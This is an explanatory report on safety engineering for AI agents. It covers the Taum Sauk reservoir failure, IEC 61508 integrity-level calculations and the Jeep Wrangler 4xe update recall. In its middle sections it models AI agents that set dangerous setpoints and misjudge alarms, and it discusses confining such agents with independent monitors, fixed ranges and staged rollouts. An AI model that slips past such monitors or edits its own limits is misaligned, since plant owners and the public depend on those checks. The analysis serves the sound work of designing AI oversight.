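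Nobody has established when or why the probes were raised to that height, and Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness to explain it. An internal email of October 7 gives a likely motive, which was to keep normal waves from causing "nuisance trips". The same email notes that the lower probe should have reacted on September 27 if the water was really four inches below the wall. It also includes an offer to lower the probes, but they were not moved.

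### Either probe, or both

The consulting engineer also changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop. The panel's report dates this change to December 2004 in its main text and to February 15, 2005, in its chronology. The engineer made a similar change to a pair of probes near the bottom of the reservoir, which protect the plant while it generates. The reason was apparently that false signals had been shutting down the generators. The engineer later said the change to the upper pair was for consistency.

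| Lower probe | Upper probe | If either probe stops the pumps | If both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Pumps run | Pumps run |
| Wet | Dry | Pumps stop | Pumps run |
| Dry | Wet | Pumps stop | Pumps run |
| Wet | Wet | Pumps stop | Pumps stop |

The two rules differ only when the probes disagree. Rising water reaches the lower probe first, so if the lower probe reads dry while the upper one reads wet, something is broken. Continuing to pump is right if the upper probe is giving a false signal, but it could be disastrous if the lower probe is dead.

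Suppose each probe has a 1 percent chance of signaling falsely in a given month and a 1 percent chance of failing when water reaches it, and that the faults are independent. If either of two probes can stop the pumps, false stops occur in about 2 percent of months (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), but a needed stop fails only when both probes fail, which happens 1 time in 10,000. If both probes must signal before the pumps stop, false stops occur in 1 month in 10,000, but about 2 percent of needed stops fail. With three probes, any two of which can stop the pumps, both rates are about 3 in 10,000.

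The two probes were less independent than the arithmetic assumes. They hung inches apart in the same pipe, so a high wave could wet both, and requiring them to agree did less to prevent false stops from waves than it would have with independent probes. The delay had a smaller drawback. Between July and November 2005 the plant's software logged four false or unexplained alarms from the upper probe, none longer than nine seconds. A ten-second delay would have ignored them all while letting in about an eighth of an inch of extra water with one pump running.

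The backup had two further weaknesses. Only the upper probe could raise an alarm or leave a record in the log. On September 16, 2005, someone left two letters out of a variable name in the program for one of the pumps, which cut that pump off from the probes. The mistake made no difference in December because that pump had already stopped.

It is unclear whether different shutdown logic would have prevented the breach. FERC's staff calculated that the lower probe alone, with a ten-second delay, would have stopped the last pump and kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. Water would still have spilled over the lowest wall panel, but the section that broke was several inches higher, so an earlier stop might have saved it. However, the investigating panel's estimates of the highest water level begin at roughly the height of the lower probe. If the water rose only that far,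 the probe might not have stayed wet long enough to stop the pump.

The heights of the probes seem to have mattered more than the 60-second delay or the rule that both probes must agree. Even with that delay and rule, the probes would have stopped the pump with about nine inches to spare if they had been in their original positions. Hendron and colleagues list the probes' height among the primary causes.

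### The last half hour

One pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 a.m., but the other kept raising the water by about a foot every 15 minutes. FERC's staff estimated that the water began to spill at 4:55, while Hendron and colleagues put it at about 5:07. The owner's consultant, Rizzo Associates, calculated that the structure began to fail 10 to 13 minutes after the overflow started, according to a summary by Ameren, AmerenUE's parent company. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials gives only 6 to 7 minutes of overflow.

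Even 20 minutes would have helped only someone who knew about the problem, but no alarm sounded and the screens showed more than three feet of margin. At 5:15 the operator stopped the last pump by hand, following an instruction to finish just short of the automatic stop. The wall failed at about the same time. The operator first logged odd readings at 5:38. At 5:41, with the reservoir almost empty, an emergency dispatcher took a call about water on the highway.

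### Why nobody noticed the loss

Nearly every change had a sensible reason. The delay and the agreement rule dealt with false signals, the higher probes probably dealt with waves, and the offset and lower setpoints let the plant run until someone could fix the pipes. AmerenUE had the repair materials by November 23, but it had trouble booking a diver and planned the work for the spring of 2006.

There was also pressure to change settings to avoid false stops, which interrupt pumping and prompt complaints. There was no similar pressure to keep backups working, because a failed backup causes no trouble until it is needed. FERC found no formal process for controlling changes to the PLC programs. The people who made changes decided how much to test them, and few records explain why the changes were made.

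The tests that were done could not reveal the main fault. In February 2005 contractors lowered the backup probes into the water and confirmed that the alarm worked. This tested the circuit but not whether the probes were installed at the right height, much as Olympic's mechanic had tested only the small pilot mechanism of a relief valve. Finding the fault required comparing the probe heights with a survey of the wall. AmerenUE had measured the wall's lowest panel on November 6, 2004, nine days before it put the reservoir back into operation.

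An AI agent asked to reduce false stops could easily propose the same delay, offset and agreement rule, citing good evidence for each from the alarm log. A person approving the requests one at a time would probably accept them. The agent or the approver would need the survey and a running record of how much protection remained to see the danger, and the controller's program contains neither.

AmerenUE did not tell its regulator, FERC, about the overtopping in September, the faulty readings or the changed settings until after the failure. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006) required the company to pay a $10 million civil penalty and to spend $5 million on projects near the plant. Water Power Magazine reported that the penalty was the agency's largest ever in a hydroelectric case. AmerenUE neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations. It also had to appoint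 a chief dam safety engineer, who must approve any change to a dam's control system before it takes effect. The process industry has similar formal rules for changes to safety functions.

Missouri's authorities examined motives more closely. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2007), a Highway Patrol report found that the company had adjusted the gauges to keep the plant at full capacity and had removed them before state inspectors arrived. The Southeast Missourian reported that the state utility commission blamed management in its report, but that the commission's chairman said the investigation indicated managers had not intentionally tampered with evidence. The Highway Patrol's claim about capacity fits the raised probes better than it fits the October change, which reduced the amount of water the plant could store.

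Hendron and colleagues also count the missing spillway among the primary causes; one large enough for the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure whatever the settings were. They treat the weak embankment as secondary, while Rizzo Associates named its instability as the root cause. Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir of about the same age, also had no spillway, and its pumps once overfilled it, but its embankment held. That embankment was made of cleaner, well-compacted rock and had a gentler outer slope.

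## The process industry standard: how much protection a wrong setpoint needs

AmerenUE, the owner of Taum Sauk, had no formal process for changing the settings that protected its reservoir. Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms commonly follow a standard that requires such a process. Under the same standard, plant owners calculate how reliable the automatic protection against each dangerous event must be. This simple calculation can also show how much risk an AI agent that picks setpoints would add, if someone can estimate how often the agent is dangerously wrong.

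The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, published the general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and its current edition in 2010. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, manufacturers certify sensors and controllers under IEC 61508, and plant owners and engineering companies follow IEC 61511 when they assemble those products into a protection system and maintain it. Carmakers have their own standard derived from IEC 61508, with its own grades, called ASILs.

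### Control and protection

A plant's control system keeps the process where the operators want it. If the process passes a limit, a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic and valves brings it to a safe state.

In an invented example, a heated vessel can withstand 12 bar. The controller adjusts the heat to hold a setpoint of 6 bar. An alarm sounds in the control room at 8 bar, the SIS cuts the heat at 10, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 11. If someone types 16 instead of 6, the controller keeps heating toward 16 bar, but the SIS still cuts the heat at 10 because its limit does not depend on the setpoint.

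This only works if the two systems are separate. If they shared one pressure sensor and it stuck at 5 bar, the controller would keep adding heat and the SIS, also reading 5 bar, would not stop it. If an engineer put the 10-bar limit in the same PLC program as the setpoint, a person or agent with access to that program could set both incorrectly in one edit.

### Sixteen phases, from first concept to scrapping

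IEC 61508 organizes its requirements around a safety life cycle of 16 phases. The first five cover analyzing what could go wrong and how much protection each danger needs. The next eight cover planning, building, installing and validating that protection. The last three are operation (which can last 10 to 30 years), modification and decommissioning.

At process plants, specialists often do the analysis in a workshop called a hazard and operability study. They go through the plant section by section and combine quantities such as pressure or flow with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. For the heated vessel, they would soon identify a wrong setpoint as a possible cause of "more pressure".

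The results go into a safety requirements specification, which the owner must keep up to date for as long as the plant exists. Under IEC 61511, independent assessors must review the work before start-up and at regular intervals afterward, such as every five years.

### Random and systematic failures

Hardware can fail at random. Nobody can predict when a particular valve spring will crack, but records from thousands of similar springs show how often to expect it. Engineers can use that rate in their calculations, and they can reduce the risk by adding a second valve or testing more often.

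A systematic failure follows predictably from its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or the documentation. Software failures are systematic because a faulty program fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, and a second computer running the same program fails at the same moment. Settings can fail systematically too. At Taum Sauk, both backup probes worked but were positioned too high.

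The standard requires designers to calculate the probability of random hardware failures and to guard against systematic failures by following prescribed working methods. These methods get stricter as more depends on the system. For instance, designers must document each step of development at every level, but more thoroughly at the higher levels.

### The four levels

The safety integrity level (SIL) sets how probable a failure may be and how strict the working methods must be. It applies to a single safety function, such as "cut the heat at 10 bar", not to a whole SIS. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act.

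| SIL | Probability of failing on demand (less than one demand a year) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
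| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand. A function that fails once in 200 demands makes the accident 200 times less frequent, which puts it in SIL 2. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run anything that dependable, although many railway signaling functions meet it.

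### A layer-of-protection calculation

Many plants use layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, to find the SIL that a function needs. The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by each existing layer's probability of failing to stop it, then compares the result with a target.

The frequencies and probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose people at the heated vessel enter a dangerously high setpoint 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond properly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without an SIS, the vessel would burst this often:

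0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

The target is once in 100,000 years. Lundteigen gives a similar figure for offshore platforms, where companies typically accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at most once in 10,000 years, and often at most once in 100,000 years from any single cause. To meet the target, the SIS has to reduce the risk by a factor of 10. This is the lower boundary of SIL 1, and Lundteigen picks the stricter option in borderline cases, so the function needs SIL 1.

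This sum does not include the controller. An analyst may count an ordinary control system as a protection layer only if the trouble did not start there, and even then must assume it fails at least 1 time in 10. In this case the trouble started in the controller, which drives the pressure toward the wrong setpoint.

If an AI agent takes over the setpoint and makes 10 changes a day, or 3,650 a year, with a hazardous error in one change out of 10,000, it produces 0.365 dangerous setpoints a year. The third column covers an agent that also responds to the alarm in place of the operator.

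| | People choose the setpoint | Agent chooses the setpoint | Agent also handles the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous setpoints per year | 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Alarm response fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bursts per year without an SIS | 0.0001 | 0.000365 | 0.00365 |
| Target per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Required risk reduction | 10 | 36.5 | 365 |
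| Required level | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The agent in the second column could be far more accurate than the people it replaced. If they changed the setpoint once a week, their 0.1 errors a year amount to one in 520 changes, so the agent is about 19 times less likely to make an error on each change. It still causes nearly four times as many dangerous setpoints, because it makes 70 times as many changes. To match the people's yearly total, it could set a dangerous value only once in 36,500 changes. Limiting it to one change a day would be easier and would bring the required factor down to 3.65, which is below SIL 1.

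### When the agent also handles the alarm

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. The operator's 1 in 10 chance of failure assumes that the operator did not cause the alarm. An agent that has just set 16 bar, perhaps because it misread a procedure, will probably rely on the same misreading when the alarm sounds and conclude that the alarm is mistaken or harmless. Once it has failed at the setpoint, its chance of also failing at the alarm could be close to 1, so the table gives the alarm no credit.

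That may be too harsh, since the agent would presumably catch some of its own errors. But the requirement still reaches SIL 2 if the agent mishandles more than about 27 percent of the alarms that its own setpoints cause.

A second agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning might do better, as fresh instances of Anthropic's models did when they reviewed outputs from the 2026 security incidents. But two copies of one model share their training, so the analyst could hardly treat them as independent.

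The 27 percent figure also applies to people. An operator who has watched the agent make good changes for a year may start to assume that it has a reason for the high pressure. If that operator fails to act on three alarms in ten, the vessel needs a SIL 2 function, even though every alarm still goes to a person.

Moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 costs money. In one of Lundteigen's examples, one of the standard's two design routes requires duplicate pressure transmitters for a SIL 2 function. The other allows a single transmitter, but only with well-documented failure records from the field. Most plants would spend less by leaving the alarm with an operator and checking from time to time that the operator still responds to it.

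### Why the error rate is so hard to know

The hazardous error rate of 1 in 10,000 in this calculation is invented, and measuring the real rate would be hard. If each change were an independent trial, testers would need about 30,000 changes without a single hazardous error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 10 changes a day, that would take about eight years. A simulator could run the changes much faster, but the result would hold only for the conditions the simulator covers.

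The changes aren't independent trials, because a language model's errors are largely systematic. Suppose an agent handles everything well except restarts that happen while one sensor is under repair. It could work for eleven months without a hazardous error and then make one at each of four restarts in a single week. The yearly average is a poor guide to the risk during that week. If the sensor under repair also triggers the alarm, the second layer of protection is unavailable when the agent is most likely to be wrong.

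Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which makes their errors look random. Asking twice and comparing the answers will catch some errors, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), testing cannot establish a hard upper bound on a trained system's error rate. It can give a confidence interval for the error, assuming the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. Where rare events have severe consequences, testers should include more of them than would occur naturally. For a plant, that means testing start-ups, shutdowns and broken instruments far more often than steady running.

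Errors can also be correlated across sites. If a company runs the same model in 20 plants, all 20 share any flaw in it, and a change in a supplier's data sheet could expose that flaw in every plant within days. The usual remedy is diversity, and TR 5469 suggests separate teams, different training data and different types of AI. Diversity may reduce shared errors less than expected with language models, because competing models have probably learned from much of the same text.

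An agent's model would also usually change long before the agent had built up enough field experience for designers to rely on. For devices, Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida of 30 million operating hours in at least 10 different applications, which would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years. She adds that a software upgrade can make earlier experience invalid. Suppliers of language models often release new versions within months, and a new prompt or tool can also change an agent's behavior.

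An analyst who has no trustworthy rate of dangerous setpoints can assume a high one. At one a year, the required risk reduction factor is 100 if an operator handles the alarm and 1,000 if the agent does. Each value falls on the boundary between two SILs, and Lundteigen's rule calls for SIL 2 and SIL 3 respectively. Assuming a high rate resembles the limit on credit for ordinary control systems, which applies however well a particular system has performed. It may overstate the danger from a good agent, but spending too much on an SIS is better than letting a vessel burst.

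### Management of change

A calculation like this describes the plant as it was when the calculation was done. Both standards require owners to evaluate proposed changes to an SIS before making them, a process called management of change. According to Lundteigen, the main goal is to find any reason not to make the change. The review covers new devices, firmware upgrades and longer intervals between tests. It also covers changes to setpoints and to voting, the rule for how many sensors must agree before the system acts. The staff at Taum Sauk changed both the setpoints and the voting. After a setpoint change, the team may have to return to the hazard analysis.

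Nobody could run such a review for each of an agent's 10 daily changes. Operators don't run one for everyday setpoints either, because they work within an approved range. An agent could do the same if conventional logic rejected any value outside that range. At the heated vessel, a 7 bar ceiling that the agent cannot edit would block the 16 bar setpoint.

A new version of the model is harder to handle, because the first line of the calculation may no longer be true even though the SIS hasn't changed. TR 5469 recommends that developers prepare a protocol in advance, listing the events that can trigger a change and what to do about each. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly calls for configuration control to cover data, AI algorithms and third-party code as well as hardware. If the supplier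 hosts the model, the owner would need a contract that fixes the version. Otherwise, the supplier could update the model without anyone at the plant approving the change.

### What IEC 61508 contains on AI

The standard gives slightly more guidance on AI inside the safety function than on AI outside it, the case discussed so far. The 2010 edition lists AI among its techniques for software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the entry as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. The standard still allows designers to use a technique that is "not recommended", but they should justify it.

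Lundteigen goes further and concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The entry alone would not support that, because its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which covers a narrow use. Her stronger argument rests on what the standard expects of any safety software. Designers need a correct specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. Reviewers need code that they can check line by line and understand. The function also has to behave as specified on every demand, and a model with gaps in its training may not. The two readings probably have the same practical result, since a designer who tried to justify a language model at SIL 2 would have to meet all of these expectations.

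The standard's informative part is more favorable to AI. The blog post quotes a sentence from it suggesting that AI could efficiently support supervisory actions in "diverse channels of a system", meaning alongside other equipment that does the same job differently.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 replaces the single table entry with a grid. One axis is the AI's role, illustrated here with examples from the heated vessel.

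| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the heated vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when to cut the heat |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for failing sensors in the SIS |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while people develop the safety system | A model helps to write the SIS program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An agent picks setpoints |
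| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent summarizes yesterday's production |

The other axis is the class of technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can make up the difference with additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III more often than Class I.

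An agent that picks setpoints seems to belong to level C. TR 5469's example of this level is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the agent in the calculation above did when it raised the rate of dangerous setpoints from 0.1 to 0.365 a year. If the agent's language model is in Class III, which seems likely for now, the grid has no recognized way to justify using it at level C. The owner would have to find enough additional methods to move the model into Class II, or restrict the agent until it can no longer affect the safety function, which would put it at level D. A fixed range of permitted setpoints that the agent cannot edit would be a step toward level D.

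In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how anyone can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. The grid doesn't resolve this, but it improves on one line in a table because it shows which uses need an answer.

### TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508

A technical report can only inform, so ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, gives its scope as AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Users are to apply it alongside existing safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the second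 part as guidance on the same subjects. The third part will contain examples. It was still a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period closed on April 11 of that year.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. National committees voted between February and May 2025 on a draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). IEC registered the final text of the hardware part for approval on May 29, 2026. Voting on the general part closed on November 13, according to IEC (2026), but the edition was still in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

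The new edition will adopt the technology classes. In a draft that BSI released for comment, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. A designer with a Class II model will therefore need both documents, but the new edition could well appear before TS 22440 is finished. Some of the other changes IEC lists also matter for agents. The general part will set levels of independence for the people who check safety work, and the hardware part will add requirements on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate devices.

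### Keeping AI out of safety functions

Most protective functions in a process plant are simple. A function such as "cut the heat at 10 bar" needs a sensor, a comparison and a switch, and engineers can test all of it. Using a language model for this would add ways to fail without improving the comparison.

Safety arguments also usually depend on the system being simple. According to the IET guidance, they traditionally rest on proof that the system behaves deterministically and that this behavior is safe across everything it does. AI development methods differ so much from those in the standards that developers need another kind of argument, and good practice for making one is not yet settled. The IET recommends precaution where the consequences can be severe and the uncertainty is real, as is the case with a vessel full of flammable material.

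Supporters of AI can point to the history of the PLC. Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many distrusted the new programmable controllers. Lundteigen lists their objections: software was harder to understand and verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. Today certified PLCs run safety functions all over the world and report their own faults, which the relays could not do. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to make PLCs safe for this use.

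The early objections to PLCs were much like the current objections to AI, and the industry overcame them with better methods, so it might do so again. But an engineer can read a PLC program and restrict it to a few well-understood building blocks, and nobody can yet do that with the parameters of a large language model. Until somebody can, the history of the PLC supports continuing the research more than installing the model.

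Simple instruments cannot detect every danger. TR 5469 mentions pedestrian detection, which nobody can specify completely. A camera with a trained model might detect a worker beside a machine, or a leak too far from any gas detector. Such a model can prevent some accidents when added to conventional protection, even if it misses many, as long as the owner doesn't count it towards the required protection and it cannot switch anything else off.

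### AI behind a conventional monitor

Another arrangement leaves the AI in charge of normal operation and puts a conventional safety function around it. TR 5469 describes several versions. A monitor can check the AI's output or the state of the process, and switch to a simple backup controller or cut the power when it detects an unsafe condition. A "safety cage" limits the AI's commands to a range that engineers set in advance. The SIL then applies to the monitor, which engineers can verify by the usual methods.

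This is much the better option for an agent that picks setpoints, and a plant with a proper SIS already has most of it. Unlike a monitor that checks the agent's commands, one that watches the pressure also reacts when the agent fails to send a command the process needs.

The monitor's limits are hard to set. Pressure in a heated vessel keeps rising for a while after the heat goes off. If it typically climbs another 1.5 bar, a monitor that acts at 11 bar will let it reach 12.5 in a vessel built for 12. The monitor has to act while the process can still be brought to a safe state, and the last point at which that is possible can be hard to calculate when many quantities interact. Very tight limits are safe but leave the AI with little to decide.

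A human supervisor is a weak substitute for the monitor. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. In a plant, an operator could likewise override a cautious agent that has reacted to a real hazard.

Plant owners should also not treat the monitor as part of normal control. An agent that makes 100 changes a day at the same error rate would produce 3.65 dangerous setpoints a year, and if it also handles the alarms, most of those setpoints could reach the SIS. With more than one demand a year, the SIS would no longer be a rarely used backup, and its designers would have to meet the hourly failure limits in the last column of the SIL table. An owner who sees the SIS act several times a year should find out what the agent is doing wrong, even if the SIS has worked every time.

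## The Jeep Wrangler 4xe update of October 2025: a software release that cut drive power

Process plants can keep their protection systems separate from the computers that people reconfigure every day. This is harder in cars, because many of their computers exchange messages with one another. On Friday, October 10, 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for the infotainment and connected services of its plug-in hybrid Wrangler, the 4xe. That weekend, owners reported that their cars were losing power, some on the highway.

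A week after the release, the manufacturer, FCA US (the North American subsidiary of Stellantis), recalled 24,238 vehicles in the United States. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries.

### From the cellular module to the wheels

Carmakers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) describes a fault involving two of the car's computers: the telematics box module, which connects the car to the cellular network, and the hybrid control processor, which manages the hybrid drive. WardsAuto describes the processor as the central computer of these models.

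The new software on the telematics module could leave communication between the two computers incomplete. The hybrid processor could then reset, and a reset on the road could cut drive power. FCA US said drivers would get no warning.

The telematics module is not involved in driving the car, but some popular features require it to exchange data with the hybrid processor, which is. The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update* lists three: starting the car from a phone app, maps that account for the remaining electric range, and vehicle health reports. The hybrid processor therefore has to handle the module's messages, and a bad one can disturb it.

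FCA US left the report's field for the cause blank, so it is not publicly known why the processor reset instead of ignoring the bad communication. One possible cause is a watchdog, a timer that many control computers use to restart the processor if its program stops responding. A program that waits too long for the rest of a message can set off the watchdog. Restarting is a sensible way to revive a frozen computer unless the car needs that computer to keep moving at highway speed.

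FCA US's *Safety Recall ZB7 / NHTSA 22V-865* (2023) covered an earlier defect in about 62,900 Wranglers, whose engines could shut down because of "diagnostic reactions to faults caused by loss of communication". The software that looked for faults could respond to a communication problem by shutting down the engine. The 2025 defect is separate, but in both cases the outcome depended on how the receiving computer reacted as well as on what went wrong with the message. If the hybrid processor had discarded incomplete messages and kept the car running, the bad update would have been only a nuisance, because a driver can manage without remote start for a day.

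In Leveson's scheme, this is a control action that stopped too soon, because the processor stopped commanding drive power while the car still needed it.

### From release to recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, October 10 | Jeep releases the update; FCA US receives the first reports that may relate to it |
| Saturday, October 11 | A Jeep representative warns owners on a forum not to install it; in the evening Jeep sends out an automatic return to the old version |
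| Tuesday, October 14 | NHTSA tells FCA US of more than 200 complaints, and Transport Canada of 7; FCA US's safety compliance group opens an investigation |
| Thursday, October 16 | FCA US decides that the cars have a safety defect |
| Friday, October 17 | FCA US files the recall report |
| Wednesday, October 22 | NHTSA asks for an amended report that describes the remedy |
| Thursday, October 23 | FCA US notifies dealers of the recall, with a stop on sales of the affected cars |
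| Thursday, November 20 | FCA US mails interim letters to owners |

Jeep's engineers and customer service staff reacted within about a day. The safety compliance group opened its investigation three days after the forum warning, on the same day two governments got in touch. That delay probably made little difference to drivers, since Jeep was already sending the old software back to the cars. But the first response depended on people noticing complaints over a weekend. Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, thought releasing the update on a Friday had likely made the problem worse, and reported that at least a few dealers did not know the update was the cause.

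By October 15, FCA US had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault, and no warranty claims. The total of 235 is roughly one for every hundred recalled vehicles, but the share that lost power could be higher or lower, because one car may appear in several records and some affected owners may not have contacted the company. FCA US also estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. That presumably means they all received the faulty software, since the company called the communication problem "intermittent" in a statement that The Autopian published.

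Some of the complaints may have had other causes. In July 2024, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 68 complaints of lost power in the Wrangler 4xe, including some about cars already repaired for the earlier defect. Still, more than 200 complaints within days of one release strongly suggest that the update was at fault.

FCA US described its interim measure as "an update to the backend policy" but did not explain the term, which may refer to the automatic return to the old software that Bell described. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) reports that returning to the old version fixed the problem and was safe, because the update had not repaired anything critical.

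The permanent remedy took longer. FCA US told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it was "not currently available" and that the company would write again. Copies of the recall notice on two websites, DealerRater's *Find Existing Jeep Wrangler 4xe Car Recalls* and itsrecalled's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe recalled over injury risk*, still describe the remedy as under development, though these may be out of date. The only official description of the cause is the phrase "software error" in NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025).

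### One error, thousands of cars

Defective mechanical parts usually fail in one car at a time, so the manufacturer has a chance to warn other owners after the first failures. A software error can reach every car that installs the release on the same weekend, making each one dangerous to drive.

Updates installed in a workshop spread more slowly. For the earlier defect, FCA US had dealers connect a battery charger, check the car for existing faults, update its control computers in a fixed order and scan it again. The company estimated that this would take one hour. No dealer can do that to thousands of cars in a weekend, and if the new software had stopped cars from working, mechanics would probably have noticed after the first few. But workshop updates also take longer to fix a dangerous fault. Jeep began restoring the old software about a day after the release, which it could not have done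 through its dealers.

Owners had to click on a pop-up message before the car would install the October update, but they had no way to judge whether the software was safe. The approval step had an unplanned benefit, because it spread out the installations. Owners who had not accepted the update by Saturday could still heed the forum warning if they happened to read that forum.

Manufacturers can deliberately spread out installations with a staged release, in which they send the new software to a small share of the fleet, watch for trouble, and send it to a larger share only if none appears. Volkswagen (2025), for example, told dealers in the United States and Canada that it was releasing one update "in waves". FCA US's defect report doesn't state whether the Jeep release was staged.

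The size of the first wave matters. If 1 in 100 owners of the 24,238 recalled vehicles reported a problem within five days, there would be about 242 reports, which is close to the number of records FCA US had.

| First wave | Cars | Expected reports in five days | Chance of no reports at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the fleet | 242 | 2.4 | 9 percent |
| 5 percent of the fleet | 1,212 | 12 | About 1 in 200,000 |
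| Whole fleet at once | 24,238 | 242 | Practically zero |

Sending the update to 1 percent of owners first would expose the fewest drivers, but a carmaker could easily miss two or three complaints among its ordinary calls, particularly for a model that already had a history of losing power. Sending it to 5 percent would produce a clear signal and still spare the other 95 percent. Either way, someone has to watch for the reports and have the authority to stop the release.

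A carmaker could detect a problem sooner if cars reported resets automatically. That might not have worked well here, because vehicle health reports depend on the link that the update disturbed. A fault that stops a car can also stop it from reporting the fault, so the carmaker should also treat a sudden loss of reports from updated cars as a warning.

The wait between waves also has to be long enough for an error to appear. Five days would have been plenty for the Jeep update, but the bug in Nest's thermostats took two weeks to appear. Waiting is risky if the update repairs something dangerous, because the cars in the last wave keep the old fault longest. The October update didn't need to be rushed for that reason, if Hurd is right that it wasn't fixing anything critical.

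### Too late for a driver on the highway

Restoring the old version repairs the software of a stationary car. According to Bell, the owner had to turn the car on in a place with good cellular coverage, leave it on for at least ten minutes, turn it off and on again, and check that the instrument panel showed no fault. The replacement arrived without a pop-up message, so an owner who didn't know about it had no obvious way to tell whether the car had received it.

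A driver who loses power in traffic has much less time. In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) in the middle lane loses drive power and slows by about 1 mile per hour every second. After 20 seconds it is travelling at 45 miles per hour and has covered about a third of a mile (490 meters), while the traffic behind is closing in at 20 miles per hour. In those 20 seconds the driver has to understand what has happened, find a gap and reach the shoulder, if the road has one. The software repair takes at least 10 minutes, even if it starts at once.

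Stopping may not end the problem. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* described cars that displayed a message to shift into park and then would not shift back into drive, so a driver who obeyed it in a traffic lane could have been stuck there. A reader commenting under The Autopian's article wrote that their brother's Jeep shut off several times on the highway that Saturday. According to the commenter, a dealer could not interpret the fault codes, and the two drove home for four hours with the air conditioning and radio off. Nobody appears to have checked that account, but it fits what Bell reported about uninformed dealers.

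A warning before they set out was the most useful measure for drivers. A week after the release, The Drive's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* advised people whose cars were misbehaving to try driving without the hybrid and electric modes and to accept the next update. It told everyone else to put off all updates. An owner who was unsure which software the car had could easily follow the wrong advice.

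### What authority to give an AI agent

Nothing in the recall documents suggests that AI had any part in this fault. But an AI agent could do much of the work on a vehicle update, and its authority would vary greatly by task.

| Task | What the agent can change | What can still stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a module | A proposed version of the software | Review, testing and the decision to release |
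| Test the software | The evidence on which people base that decision | Other tests, and people who ask what the agent left out |
| Manage the release | The number of cars that run the new version | The size of each wave and the power to halt it |
| Operate functions in one car, as an in-car assistant | That car's settings, at once | Limits in the car's own controllers, and the driver |

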